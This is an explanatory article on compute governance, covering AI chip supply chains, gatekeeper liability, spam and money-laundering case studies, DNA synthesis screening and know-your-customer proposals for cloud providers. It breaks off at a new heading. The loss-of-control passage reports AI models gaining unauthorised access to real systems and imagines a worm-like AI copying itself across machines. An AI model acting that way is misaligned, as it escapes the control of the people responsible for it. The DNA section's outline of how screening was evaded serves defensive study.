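# Regulating AI through compute providers and other bottlenecks

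## How AI computing is supplied and who controls access to it

Compute governance is the use of computing power, or *compute*, as a tool of AI policy. The most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of compute to build and run, and a fairly small number of companies supply much of it. Researchers and some governments have proposed legally requiring those companies to check who their customers are, keep records of heavy use, report very large training runs, and cut off customers who break the rules. Suppliers would then help enforce rules that mainly concern the AI developers who use their machines.

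### What the computing is for

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Developers set the weights by *training* the model. They run huge quantities of data through it and adjust the weights a little at a time to bring the output closer to what they want. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs, which people with the right expertise combine. Training takes more compute than any other part of development. Afterwards developers usually *fine-tune* the model, training it further on a smaller body of material so that, for example, it follows instructions or handles legal documents better. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers or actions. A single answer takes almost no compute compared with a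 training run, but a popular service runs many copies of its model at once, all day, so inference also fills data centres.

The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. (Engineers write the speed of a chip, in operations per second, almost the same way.) If one AI chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would need about 3,200 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Split perfectly across 220,000 such chips, the same run would take a little over five days. One data centre, Colossus 1, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed in May 2026 to rent all of the data centre's capacity.

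No real run spreads its work perfectly across chips, because the chips must constantly exchange results and lose time waiting for one another. Developers therefore want their chips in one place with very fast connections. Sastry and colleagues use *cluster* for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart, but they add that AI clusters are usually housed together in large data centres because communication over distance is costly.

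Developers keep paying for bigger clusters because a model's performance on its training task improves predictably with compute. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimate that the compute used for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. They also point out that a model can be highly capable without being among the largest. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold better than any human can, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, around a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

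### From chip-making machines to AI models

The supply chain starts with the equipment for chip factories, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon with ultraviolet light. The best-known maker of these machines is the Dutch firm ASML. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, but most of them own no factories and hire manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them. The finished chips go into servers in data centres, whose operators provide the building, electricity and cooling. A compute provider sells access to the servers, and an AI developer uses them to train a model and then sells access to the model.

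Each of these parties has something to withhold, and each keeps a different amount of control after it has delivered.

| Party | What it supplies | What it can refuse | What it still controls after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment maker | Machines for chip factories | Sale of a machine | Spare parts and servicing |
| Chip designer or manufacturer | AI chips | Sale of chips, or a place in the production queue | Later orders, software updates, support |
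| Data-centre operator | Building, power, cooling | Space and electricity | The door and the power supply |
| Compute provider | Use of running machines | An account, more capacity, continued use | The machines |
| AI developer | Use of a model | An account, or an answer to a particular request | The model, unless it has published the weights |

A few firms dominate several of the early steps, and one company can work at more than one step. Amazon and Google sell cloud computing and also design their own AI chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on both, and on Nvidia's chips.

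The table's row for compute providers needs a tighter definition, because most of the proposed duties fall on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a compute provider as the legal entity that makes large-scale compute available for AI, regardless of which buildings the machines are in. The typical case is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent computers remotely and choose what to run on them. The definition excludes companies that only offer ready-made AI models. It includes companies that supply compute mainly to their own staff, as Meta does, because otherwise an AI company could escape the rules by describing its computing as internal.

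### Renting, renting from an investor, and owning

AI developers get compute on different terms, which affect how freely a supplier could refuse to serve them. Anthropic's contracts illustrate most of the range.

In the simplest arrangement, a developer only rents capacity from an independent company. Anthropic's deal with the cloud firm Nscale is such a rental, as described by Hsiao (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity*. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to spend the $45 billion over six years at a campus that Nscale plans to build in West Virginia. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had signed a $10 billion, six-year deal with another cloud company, Volta. Volta had only just launched, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, so a list of compute providers that a regulator drew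 up in July would not have included it.

Other providers own part of the developer they supply. In April 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest another $5 billion in Anthropic and up to $20 billion more later, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon to invest up to $25B in Anthropic*, 2026). Amazon had also built a cluster, Project Rainier, to host Anthropic's work, and it has agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. (Data centres use so much electricity that the industry measures their capacity by it.) If Amazon refused service to Anthropic, it would lose a customer and damage its own investment. But a provider that invests in a developer probably knows more about what the developer is doing than one that only rents it capacity.

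Finally, some developers own their clusters. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now includes the AI developer SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX disclosed in its share-offering document that it was training Grok 5 at its own Colossus II data centre (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceXAI was approaching a total of 1.44 million chips, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). No outside cloud company controls SpaceXAI's access to those machines, so a government that wanted to deny it compute would have to go to the chip seller or the electricity supplier, or give orders to SpaceX directly.

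SpaceX also leases its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes a post in which Musk wrote that he was content to do this because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to the newer site. SpaceX therefore trains its own models while renting machines to a direct competitor, and could in principle cut that competitor off. When Anthropic announced the deal, it listed its other suppliers: Amazon, a 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom, $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud, and a $50 billion infrastructure project with Fluidstack. Losing one supplier would hurt Anthropic and cause delay but would hardly stop its work, whereas a start-up that relies on one cloud provider is far more exposed.

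### Who can refuse, and for how long

A *gatekeeper* is a third party that can prevent wrongdoing by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. A bank, for example, can refuse to move a drug dealer's money. Cloud companies, data-centre operators and chip sellers could all act as gatekeepers for AI, but they differ in what they know and what they can do.

A cloud company knows who pays for each account, how many chips the customer uses and for how many hours. It can close an account or cap its size without affecting other customers. It ordinarily cannot see the details of a customer's work without access to the customer's code and data.

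Cloud companies often operate their own data centres. When a separate firm operates the data centre, it rents space and electricity to a cloud company that owns the servers, and it may never learn who that company's customers are. The operator can measure how much power a hall draws. It can also cut the power, but that stops every customer in the hall, including those who have done nothing wrong.

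A chip seller can refuse a sale before any computing happens, and governments can forbid it, which is how export controls on chips work. After delivery, the seller's influence drops sharply. The buyer can move the chips, resell them, or rent them to somebody the seller has never heard of. The seller can inconvenience the owner by refusing further orders or software updates, but the chips will keep working, even as they slowly fall behind newer ones. Some researchers have proposed hardware that would let an authority disable a chip remotely, which would allow some control to continue after the sale.

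A provider that rents out its machines keeps possession of them and can lock a customer out almost at once, but whether it is allowed to depends on the contract. SpaceX and Anthropic have both had to disclose the terms of their deal to investors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that, under the original terms, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. In a post quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk said the short notice was SpaceX's idea because, if compute became very tight, "we might need it back at some point". He had earlier claimed a much broader right for SpaceX to take the machines back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity", but Fortune (2026) pointed out that this condition did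 not appear in the formal press release.

The terms then got longer. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. By October Anthropic had committed up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity. Neither party could give its 90 days' notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. If SpaceX had decided in November 2026 to stop serving Anthropic, it would have had to keep the machines running into the spring, unless another clause let it suspend service. It would also have given up a lot of revenue. One customer, which press reports identify as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, although SpaceX had told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity. A law that ordered providers to cut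 off a dangerous customer promptly would have to override clauses like these or make providers write an exception into them.

### Which dangers a provider could affect

Governments could require the firms that rent out or run large clusters to find out who is using them and for what, and to refuse some of those users. Whether they should do so depends a good deal on which harm they want to prevent.

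A developer might train a dangerous model without telling anyone. Governments have relied heavily on what AI companies report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues warn that these reports may become less reliable as companies have more to gain from obscuring the results. A compute provider's records are a second source, since even ordinary billing data show how much compute a customer has bought. This works for developers who rent compute. A developer that owns its cluster would be keeping records on itself, so a regulator would want an outside check, such as the chip seller's list of deliveries.

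Misuse is a different problem, because the model may already be well known when someone uses it to break into computer networks or help make a weapon. If that person uses the developer's own service, the developer handles the requests and so is much better placed than the provider to notice. The provider matters more when the person downloads a model with published weights and runs it on rented machines, because no developer is involved. But a few chips may be enough for that, and most proposals cover only customers who use thousands. Specialised models the size of AlphaFold 2 could also fall below that limit. Sastry and colleagues accept this and think that dangers from small-scale computing probably need other remedies.

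Loss of control means an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in a way they cannot readily stop. Less serious incidents have already happened. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Heim and colleagues say a provider's tasks could include disabling a system that behaves like a computer worm, copying itself from machine to machine. A provider can switch off its own machines even when the developer is unable or unwilling to act. But it would first have to know which machines to switch off, and if copies had spread to other companies' hardware, all of those companies would have to act too.

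Trained models can also be stolen. A model is a file of weights, and anyone who copies it gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it and can remove the developer's safeguards by fine-tuning. The provider's role is mainly to secure its buildings and networks, which it already has commercial reasons to do, rather than to refuse service. These measures offer no protection once the file has been copied. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than were needed to train it, and a provider renting out those chips would have to recognise the stolen model without looking inside it.

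## Why a control at a bottleneck can work better than controls spread across a system

A law that made cloud companies check their customers would hold one firm partly responsible for another firm's conduct. Governments already do this in other fields, expecting auditors to refuse to sign false accounts, banks to report suspicious payments, and employers to turn away people who have no right to work in the country. Legal scholars have argued for forty years about when such duties make sense. The fact that a few large firms are easier to regulate than thousands of small ones does not by itself justify such a duty.

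### When a third party should have to step in

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should make gatekeepers liable for misconduct that they could have prevented. Gatekeeper liability supplements penalties on the wrongdoer and doesn't replace them. In Kraakman's account, four things have to be true before a legislator imposes it:

- Direct penalties fail to deter serious misconduct, for example because the wrongdoer is hard to find or could never pay for the damage.
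- Gatekeepers have too little private reason to act without a legal duty.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers would prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A gatekeeper's duty to prevent misconduct may be badly needed because penalties don't deter wrongdoers and nobody else has a reason to act. It will still fail if the gatekeeper can't recognise the misconduct or if wrongdoers can easily avoid the gatekeeper.

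Reliability is a particular problem when the wrongdoer chooses and pays the gatekeeper. A company that dislikes its auditor's questions can hire another auditor. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) contrasts auditors with the very large companies that US regulators have ordered to police their business partners. Facebook has had to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards, and BP has had to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms. An app developer usually needs Facebook much more than Facebook needs the developer, so it has a strong reason to comply if Facebook threatens to stop dealing with it. Van Loo considers this model too new and too little studied for firm conclusions, and he doesn't endorse it. Compute providers fall between his two types. Customers pay them, as clients pay auditors, but the smaller customers depend on them much as app developers depend on Facebook.

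In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), Tuch objected that the conditions for gatekeeper liability are numerous, complex and hard to establish. A legislator has to show that adding it to ordinary penalties deters wrongdoing more cheaply than imposing tougher penalties on the guilty company and its staff. Gatekeepers also have known weaknesses. They may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing, they depend on their clients for money, and when several work on one transaction, they may all miss wrongdoing that falls between their separate roles.

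Tuch nevertheless supports one proposal for a new gatekeeper duty, which would require gatekeepers to report their suspicions to a regulator and give them immunity if they did. His discussion is relevant to any scheme in which cloud companies report suspicious customers. Suppose a bank is selling a company's new shares to the public, suspects fraud and reports it. If the immunity is narrow, the bank must still carry out all its usual checks, and perhaps more thorough ones, because it now has a suspicion on record. A broad immunity gives it little reason to keep looking once it has filed the report. Tuch thinks the proposal's success depends on finding the right balance between the two.

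### What makes something a bottleneck

Kraakman's requirement that wrongdoers have no good alternative has a fairly exact counterpart in the mathematics of networks. In a network model of the activity, the points are people, firms and resources, and a link joins two points if money, goods or computing can pass directly between them. A *cut* is a set of links whose removal closes every route between people and what they want to do. Formally, a bottleneck is a cut that contains only a few links.

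Suppose 1,000 sellers of fake medicine can each put a shop on any of 500 web hosts, and all their customers' money passes through 3 banks. An enforcement agency could stop the trade by closing all 1,000 sellers, all 500 hosts or all 3 banks.

Investigators can use Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, to test a claim that a system has a bottleneck. The smallest number of links that must be cut to disconnect two points in a network equals the largest number of routes between them that share no links. If investigators find ten completely separate ways for sellers to get paid, closing any nine links will not stop the payments.

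The network has to include routes that wrongdoers could open, as well as those they use today. A market may lack a bottleneck even if three firms have nearly all of it. If a fourth firm could replace them within a week, closing the three would disrupt supply for only about that long. A regulator can use market concentration to judge how few firms it would have to deal with, but it needs to know the cost and delay of switching to judge how long the effect would last.

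### Few gates or many

Two small calculations, with numbers chosen purely for illustration, show where a bottleneck control gets its advantage and how it can lose it.

Suppose a single lapse anywhere is enough to cause the harm, and each party responsible for preventing it complies with probability 0.99, independently of the others. If the responsibility falls on 100 parties, the probability that all of them comply is

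0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If it falls on 5 gatekeepers instead, the probability is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95.

For 100 parties to do as well as the 5 gatekeepers, each would have to comply with probability 0.9995. The gatekeepers could each comply with a probability of only 0.82 and still match the 100 parties. A regulator with a fixed number of inspectors can also spend twenty times as long on each gatekeeper as it could on each of the 100 parties.

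This advantage depends on the assumption that one lapse is enough to cause the harm, which fits the release of an engineered virus much better than it fits spam. Where harm adds up across lapses, a bottleneck doesn't reduce the expected amount that slips through. If each party has a 1 percent chance of failing, the expected share is 1 percent whether 100 parties each handle 1 percent of the activity or 5 each handle 20 percent. The 5 gatekeepers may still be cheaper to supervise. The advantage also depends on the parties failing independently. If all 100 used the same checking software and always failed together, the probability that they all complied would be 0.99, the same as for a single gatekeeper.

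The second calculation concerns harm that a control prevents:

harm prevented = share passing the gate × chance of stopping it × share not displaced.

The last term is the share of the stopped activity that doesn't move to another route. Suppose 90 percent of a harmful activity goes through the bottleneck, the gatekeeper stops 80 percent of that, and a quarter of what it stops moves to another route. The control then prevents 54 percent of the harm (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75). If three quarters moves instead, the control prevents only 18 percent, and even a perfect gatekeeper would prevent only 22.5 percent. A regulator would then gain more from closing the other routes than from improving the control at the bottleneck.

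The terms can also affect each other, since a stricter control gives people more reason to avoid it. But the formula counts displaced activity as a complete failure, although a wrongdoer forced onto a slower or more expensive route may do less harm. For compute providers, the outcome depends heavily on whether developers of dangerous AI could do without large rented clusters.

Another weakness of a bottleneck is that once somebody learns how to fool its only check, everyone who learns the trick can get through. This is a reason to keep other checks even when the one at the bottleneck is good. If that check stops 90 percent of attempts, adding a second, unrelated check that also stops 90 percent reduces the share that gets through from 10 percent to 1 percent. Getting the same result from the first check alone would mean eliminating nine tenths of its errors, which is usually harder than adding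 a second check no better than the first. The second check adds very little, though, if it fails in the same cases as the first.

### Cutting off spammers' banks

Spam offers an unusually good test, because researchers mapped the whole business before anyone tried to close the bottleneck, and then watched what happened.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues examined everything a spammer needs to make money from an email. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010 and visited the sites behind them. They concentrated on sites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software, and placed more than 100 orders. They paid for each order with a separate prepaid Visa card so that the card's issuer could tell them which bank had collected the money.

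A single sale could involve six countries. In one case, a network of infected computers sent an advertisement for Viagra. A Russian company had registered the online shop's web address, a computer in China directed traffic to it, and a computer in Brazil hosted the shop. The payment page came from Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

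Most of these links were easy to replace. Spammers could rent a thousand infected computers in Asia for $5 to $10 and buy web addresses for less than a dollar each. Payment was harder to replace. Three banks handled it for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. (This figure weights sellers by how much spam advertised them, so it isn't a share of sales revenue.) Opening a new account to take card payments required checks by several institutions, and the researchers couldn't find even a middleman who would provide one in less than five days. They kept placing orders for another four months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one of the banks was new.

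Registration of the web addresses in the spam was also concentrated, with a single Russian firm handling almost 40 percent. But a spammer whom that firm turned away could quickly switch to one of hundreds of other registrars. In Scientific American's *Secret to Stopping Spam*, Stefan Savage, a member of the team, said that money spent on plugging technical holes would not end the spam business if those holes mattered little to it commercially.

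Not everyone expected the banks to be decisive. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) pointed out that much spam did not sell goods, and that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. In the formula above, the first point implies that the share passing the gate was lower than it seemed, and the second that the share displaced was likely to be high.

Two changes in 2011 tested whether pressure on banks could curb high-risk online sellers. In June, Visa tightened its rules for banks that served these sellers and raised the fines. Later that year, companies whose products the sellers were counterfeiting began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which could put pressure on the sellers' banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes, the organisations that ran the shops, collected the money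 and paid spammers a commission. The researchers placed 429 successful orders over two years and obtained records of roughly 170 complaints.

Complaints were very good at closing accounts. In nearly all cases, the account stopped appearing in the data within 30 days. They were much less good at closing sellers, as the next order after an account went out of use shows:

| What happened to the next order | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
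|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The difference between 18 and 21 percent is tiny with so few accounts. Complaints mostly forced sellers to move. Moving cost them money because banks hold back part of a risky seller's revenue to cover later refunds, and a seller who lost an account could lose more than $1 million with it.

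Results also differed widely between types of seller. For counterfeit software, 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints (38 percent) were followed by no further successful order, compared with 18 percent of the accounts without complaints. For medicines, the figures were 4 of 32 (13 percent) and 18 percent. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One large software manufacturer pursued all the programmes that sold its products and then each new account they opened, so even banks used to risky clients had no reason to take them on. One programme announced it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a trader on a Russian-language forum soon reported that all the others had closed too.

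That report was somewhat exaggerated. Two programmes survived by removing the complaining manufacturer's software from their shops and continuing to sell other brands, since only a brand's owner could complain about it. Sellers of medicines telephoned customers to verify orders or demanded identity documents, which made test purchases harder but also drove away genuine buyers. One marketer said that only about 10 percent of his orders were still going through. Sellers also began disguising what they sold, and the share of pharmaceutical payments with the wrong category code rose from about 10 percent at the start of the study to nearly 70 percent in its last two months.

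The evidence has limits beyond the small numbers. Brand owners chose which accounts to complain about, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Some sellers had also learned to recognise the researchers, so a failed order didn't always mean the seller had no bank.

Two of Kraakman's conditions explain most of the result. Detection was cheap, because anyone could place an order for a few tens of dollars and see which account received the money. Reliable prevention was harder. The banks had earned high fees from these sellers and were willing to drop them only when the card networks threatened penalties, and dropping a seller achieved little if another bank accepted it. Persistent complaints removed most of the alternative banks for software sellers, but not for pharmacies, which were more numerous and more profitable.

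### Banks and criminal money

Banks must look out for the proceeds of crime by identifying their customers, monitoring transactions and reporting suspicious activity, and they risk heavy fines if they don't. These duties are the nearest existing model for "know your customer" rules on compute providers. Tuch says that rules of this kind have proved effective, but he doesn't test the claim, and the best-known estimates of their effectiveness are very low.

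*Estimating Illicit Financial Flows Resulting from Drug Trafficking and Other Transnational Organized Crimes* (United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011) estimated that criminals had about $1.6 trillion available to launder through the financial system in 2009. It estimated that authorities seized or froze far less than 1 percent of what criminals laundered, probably around 0.2 percent, or about $3 billion. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Ronald Pol, 2020) estimated that anti-money laundering policy had less than a 0.1 percent impact on criminal finances, and that compliance cost more than a hundred times the amount authorities recovered.

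These numbers are weaker than they look. Nobody can observe the total amount of criminal money, so the denominator is an informed guess. More importantly, the statistics count only seizures, and the system can also prevent crime in other ways. A bank may refuse to open an account for a drug dealer, or laundering may become so expensive that some frauds are no longer worth committing. Police also seize some money without a bank's report, so banks aren't responsible for all of the small amount recovered. The estimates show that the system confiscates very little for what it costs, but not how much more crime there would be without it.

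Still, it is fairly clear why banks do worse against launderers than the card networks did against software counterfeiters. A test purchase from an illegal shop links a particular account to a particular offence. A bank that sees a transfer between two companies usually has no equivalent test, because criminal money looks like other money. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as an odd amount or an implausible business, and most transactions with those signs are innocent. Regulators punish banks for missing a launderer but seldom for filing a useless report, so banks have good reason to report anything doubtful. Tuch warns about this behaviour, in which gatekeepers protect themselves and prevent little. Banks therefore don't meet the condition of detection at reasonable cost.

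Stopping money laundering would also require controls at many points. There are thousands of banks, and launderers can carry cash across a border, buy property or put a false price on an invoice. A launderer who fails at one bank can try the next, so reliable prevention would need almost all of them to be vigilant.

A compute provider that knows only a customer's name, chips and hours of use knows about as much as a bank that sees only names and amounts. But the provider has fewer competitors than a bank, and a huge cluster is harder to split into pieces that escape notice than a sum of money is.

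### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus but had no sample of it could try to order its genes the same way. The supplier can see exactly what the customer is ordering and compare it with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins.

DNA synthesis is close to the ideal case for a gatekeeper duty. Threats of punishment may not deter somebody who is prepared to start an epidemic, and one successful order could be enough to start one. Suppliers also have too little incentive of their own to screen orders, because screening costs money and a company that skips it can charge less. The US government has acknowledged this unfair competition, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a November 2026 analysis by the Nuclear Threat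 Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

The US has been slow to legally require suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to screen orders. The government's first guidance, issued in 2010, was a voluntary best practice (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In April 2024 the White House issued a framework telling researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes this as a condition of the funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to the White House that it was still unclear whether a new version existed.

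A much tougher replacement came on November 5, 2026, and will be fully in force in October 2027. NTI reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers must also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, and the penalties include up to five years without federal funding.

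But the policy applies only to people who take federal money. Private laboratories can buy from any supplier, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. In January 2026, a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would have the Commerce Department issue binding regulations. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and cover every supplier. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks rules on access to the American market could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would want to keep their American customers.

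Biosecurity researchers have pointed to other ways to get around the rules on synthetic DNA. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but says that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rule for benchtop machines covers only new ones, not the many already in use. She adds that biologists can modify existing DNA without ordering the whole sequence.

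Tests have shown that screening can fail even when an order passes through it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt describe how, with the FBI's approval, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They disguised the orders with simple tricks such as splitting up a sequence, and 36 suppliers shipped the DNA. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested a more sophisticated method, using AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins into more than 70,000 variants with altered sequences. They ran the variants through four screening programs, and many got through. After developers patched the software, it caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to keep their harmful function. Nobody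 made the proteins in a laboratory, so the number that would have worked is unknown.

The study shows a weakness and a strength of relying on controls at a few bottlenecks. One new technique defeated several screening programs that many suppliers shared. But the researchers could warn a handful of developers privately, and a patch to a shared program improves screening for every supplier that installs it. Getting the same fix to thousands of laboratories would have been much harder.

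Those who fund and promote screening treat it as unfinished. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, calls for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also calls for keeping attackers uncertain about which suppliers would let an order through. If a fifth of suppliers don't screen, a buyer who knows which ones they are can simply order from them. A buyer who has to choose at random has a one-in-five chance of success on the first attempt, and nearly a one-in-two chance of succeeding within three attempts. Secrecy therefore helps much more if the suppliers that refuse an order also report it.

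DNA suppliers can detect many dangerous orders cheaply, whereas banks cannot do the same for criminal money. But gatekeepers must also be able to stop wrongdoers from simply going elsewhere, and DNA screening falls short mainly on this requirement, because federal rules don't cover some suppliers and a determined buyer needs only one of them. Gronvall considers screening necessary but would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help against any epidemic, including a natural one.

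## The case for making compute providers check their customers

Supporters of customer checks by compute providers think the developer of a very large AI model would find it harder to avoid the checks by switching suppliers than a buyer of dangerous DNA does, because few firms can supply thousands of linked chips. Most supporters want the checks to apply only to *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

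### Why compute is easier to control than algorithms or people

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute practical to regulate. Authorities can detect it, suppliers can deny people access to it, it comes in countable quantities, and a few companies dominate its supply. They rated other parts of AI development on the same properties, using their own judgement rather than measurements.

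| Property | Compute | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Medium | Medium | High |

A large cluster is hard to hide, unlike an algorithm, which may be a few pages of code on somebody's laptop. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its owner would need permits and a big grid connection. They concede that a government could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building also doesn't reveal which models are running there, so an inspector would still need information from the data centre's owner.

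Excluding people from compute is easy because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user from it, and two users can't use the same computing power at once. Algorithms have what some researchers call the "copy problem". Once a paper is public, anyone can easily copy it, and removing the original achieves little. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Governments have a little more control over talent, since they can refuse a researcher a visa, but Sastry and colleagues think that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit this control.

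Regulators can count chips and look up each chip model's speed and memory, but they have no comparable unit for talent. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

The claim about concentration is much stronger for chips than for cloud computing. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that took decades to develop and that only ASML makes. Cloud computing also has a few dominant firms, but newcomers such as Volta can still win very large contracts. Supporters reply that a new cloud company still needs chips, so a government with influence over the chip supply could make customer checks a condition of buying them.

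### How the checks would work

Egan and Heim (2023) set out the most detailed early plan in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They adapted banks' "know your customer" duties and addressed the plan to the US government because American companies dominate cloud computing.

The scheme would apply to a customer whose total use reached a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at about the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Two months later, they backed a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, or raise it if society became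 better at coping with such models.

Providers can apply a threshold like this from their billing records, since multiplying chip-hours by the speed of the chip gives the most compute a customer could have used. But the bill covers experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that the total may be two to four times what the final run takes, so some customers would cross the threshold without training a model that large.

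Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity by collecting proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers, and checking them against government registers. It would also have to identify every *beneficial owner*, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. This is meant to expose shell companies set up to hide who is really in charge. The customer would have to explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for and whether it planned to sublet any of it.

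Some answers would lead to further checks. Egan and Heim's examples of a high-risk customer include one with:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American exports
- owners or board members with strong ties to a country of concern
- money from an unclear source
- a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

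A provider might ask such a customer to explain its funding and refuse service if it didn't. Heim and colleagues point out that banks sometimes go further and commission intelligence reports on risky clients and their owners. They think compute providers might have to do the same if a rich and determined customer was hiding its identity.

The provider would keep tracking each customer's use, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Egan and Heim expect few customers to come near these levels, because most AI projects use a tiny fraction of the compute a frontier model takes. The provider would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without having passed the checks.

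Providers would report high-risk customers to a new unit in the Commerce Department and keep records of the customers they had served and refused. The unit could order a provider to pause or stop service, and could fine providers that ignored their duties. Egan and Heim base their case for fines on the history of banking. For more than a decade after the US began requiring banks to report large cash transactions, regulators didn't enforce the rule and banks largely ignored it. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply across the industry. Evasion also rose, as customers began splitting their deposits into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

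Supporters expect the checks to cost far less than those in banking. Financial firms in the US and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, but they have to check all their customers. Heim and Egan calculate that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on rented machines would have cost at least $350 million in 2023. Only a handful of customers could spend that much, and a provider would normally look into them anyway to make sure it got paid. The number of such customers would grow over time if the government kept the threshold fixed, because developers keep using more compute and chips keep getting cheaper to run.

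### One customer, from first request to refusal

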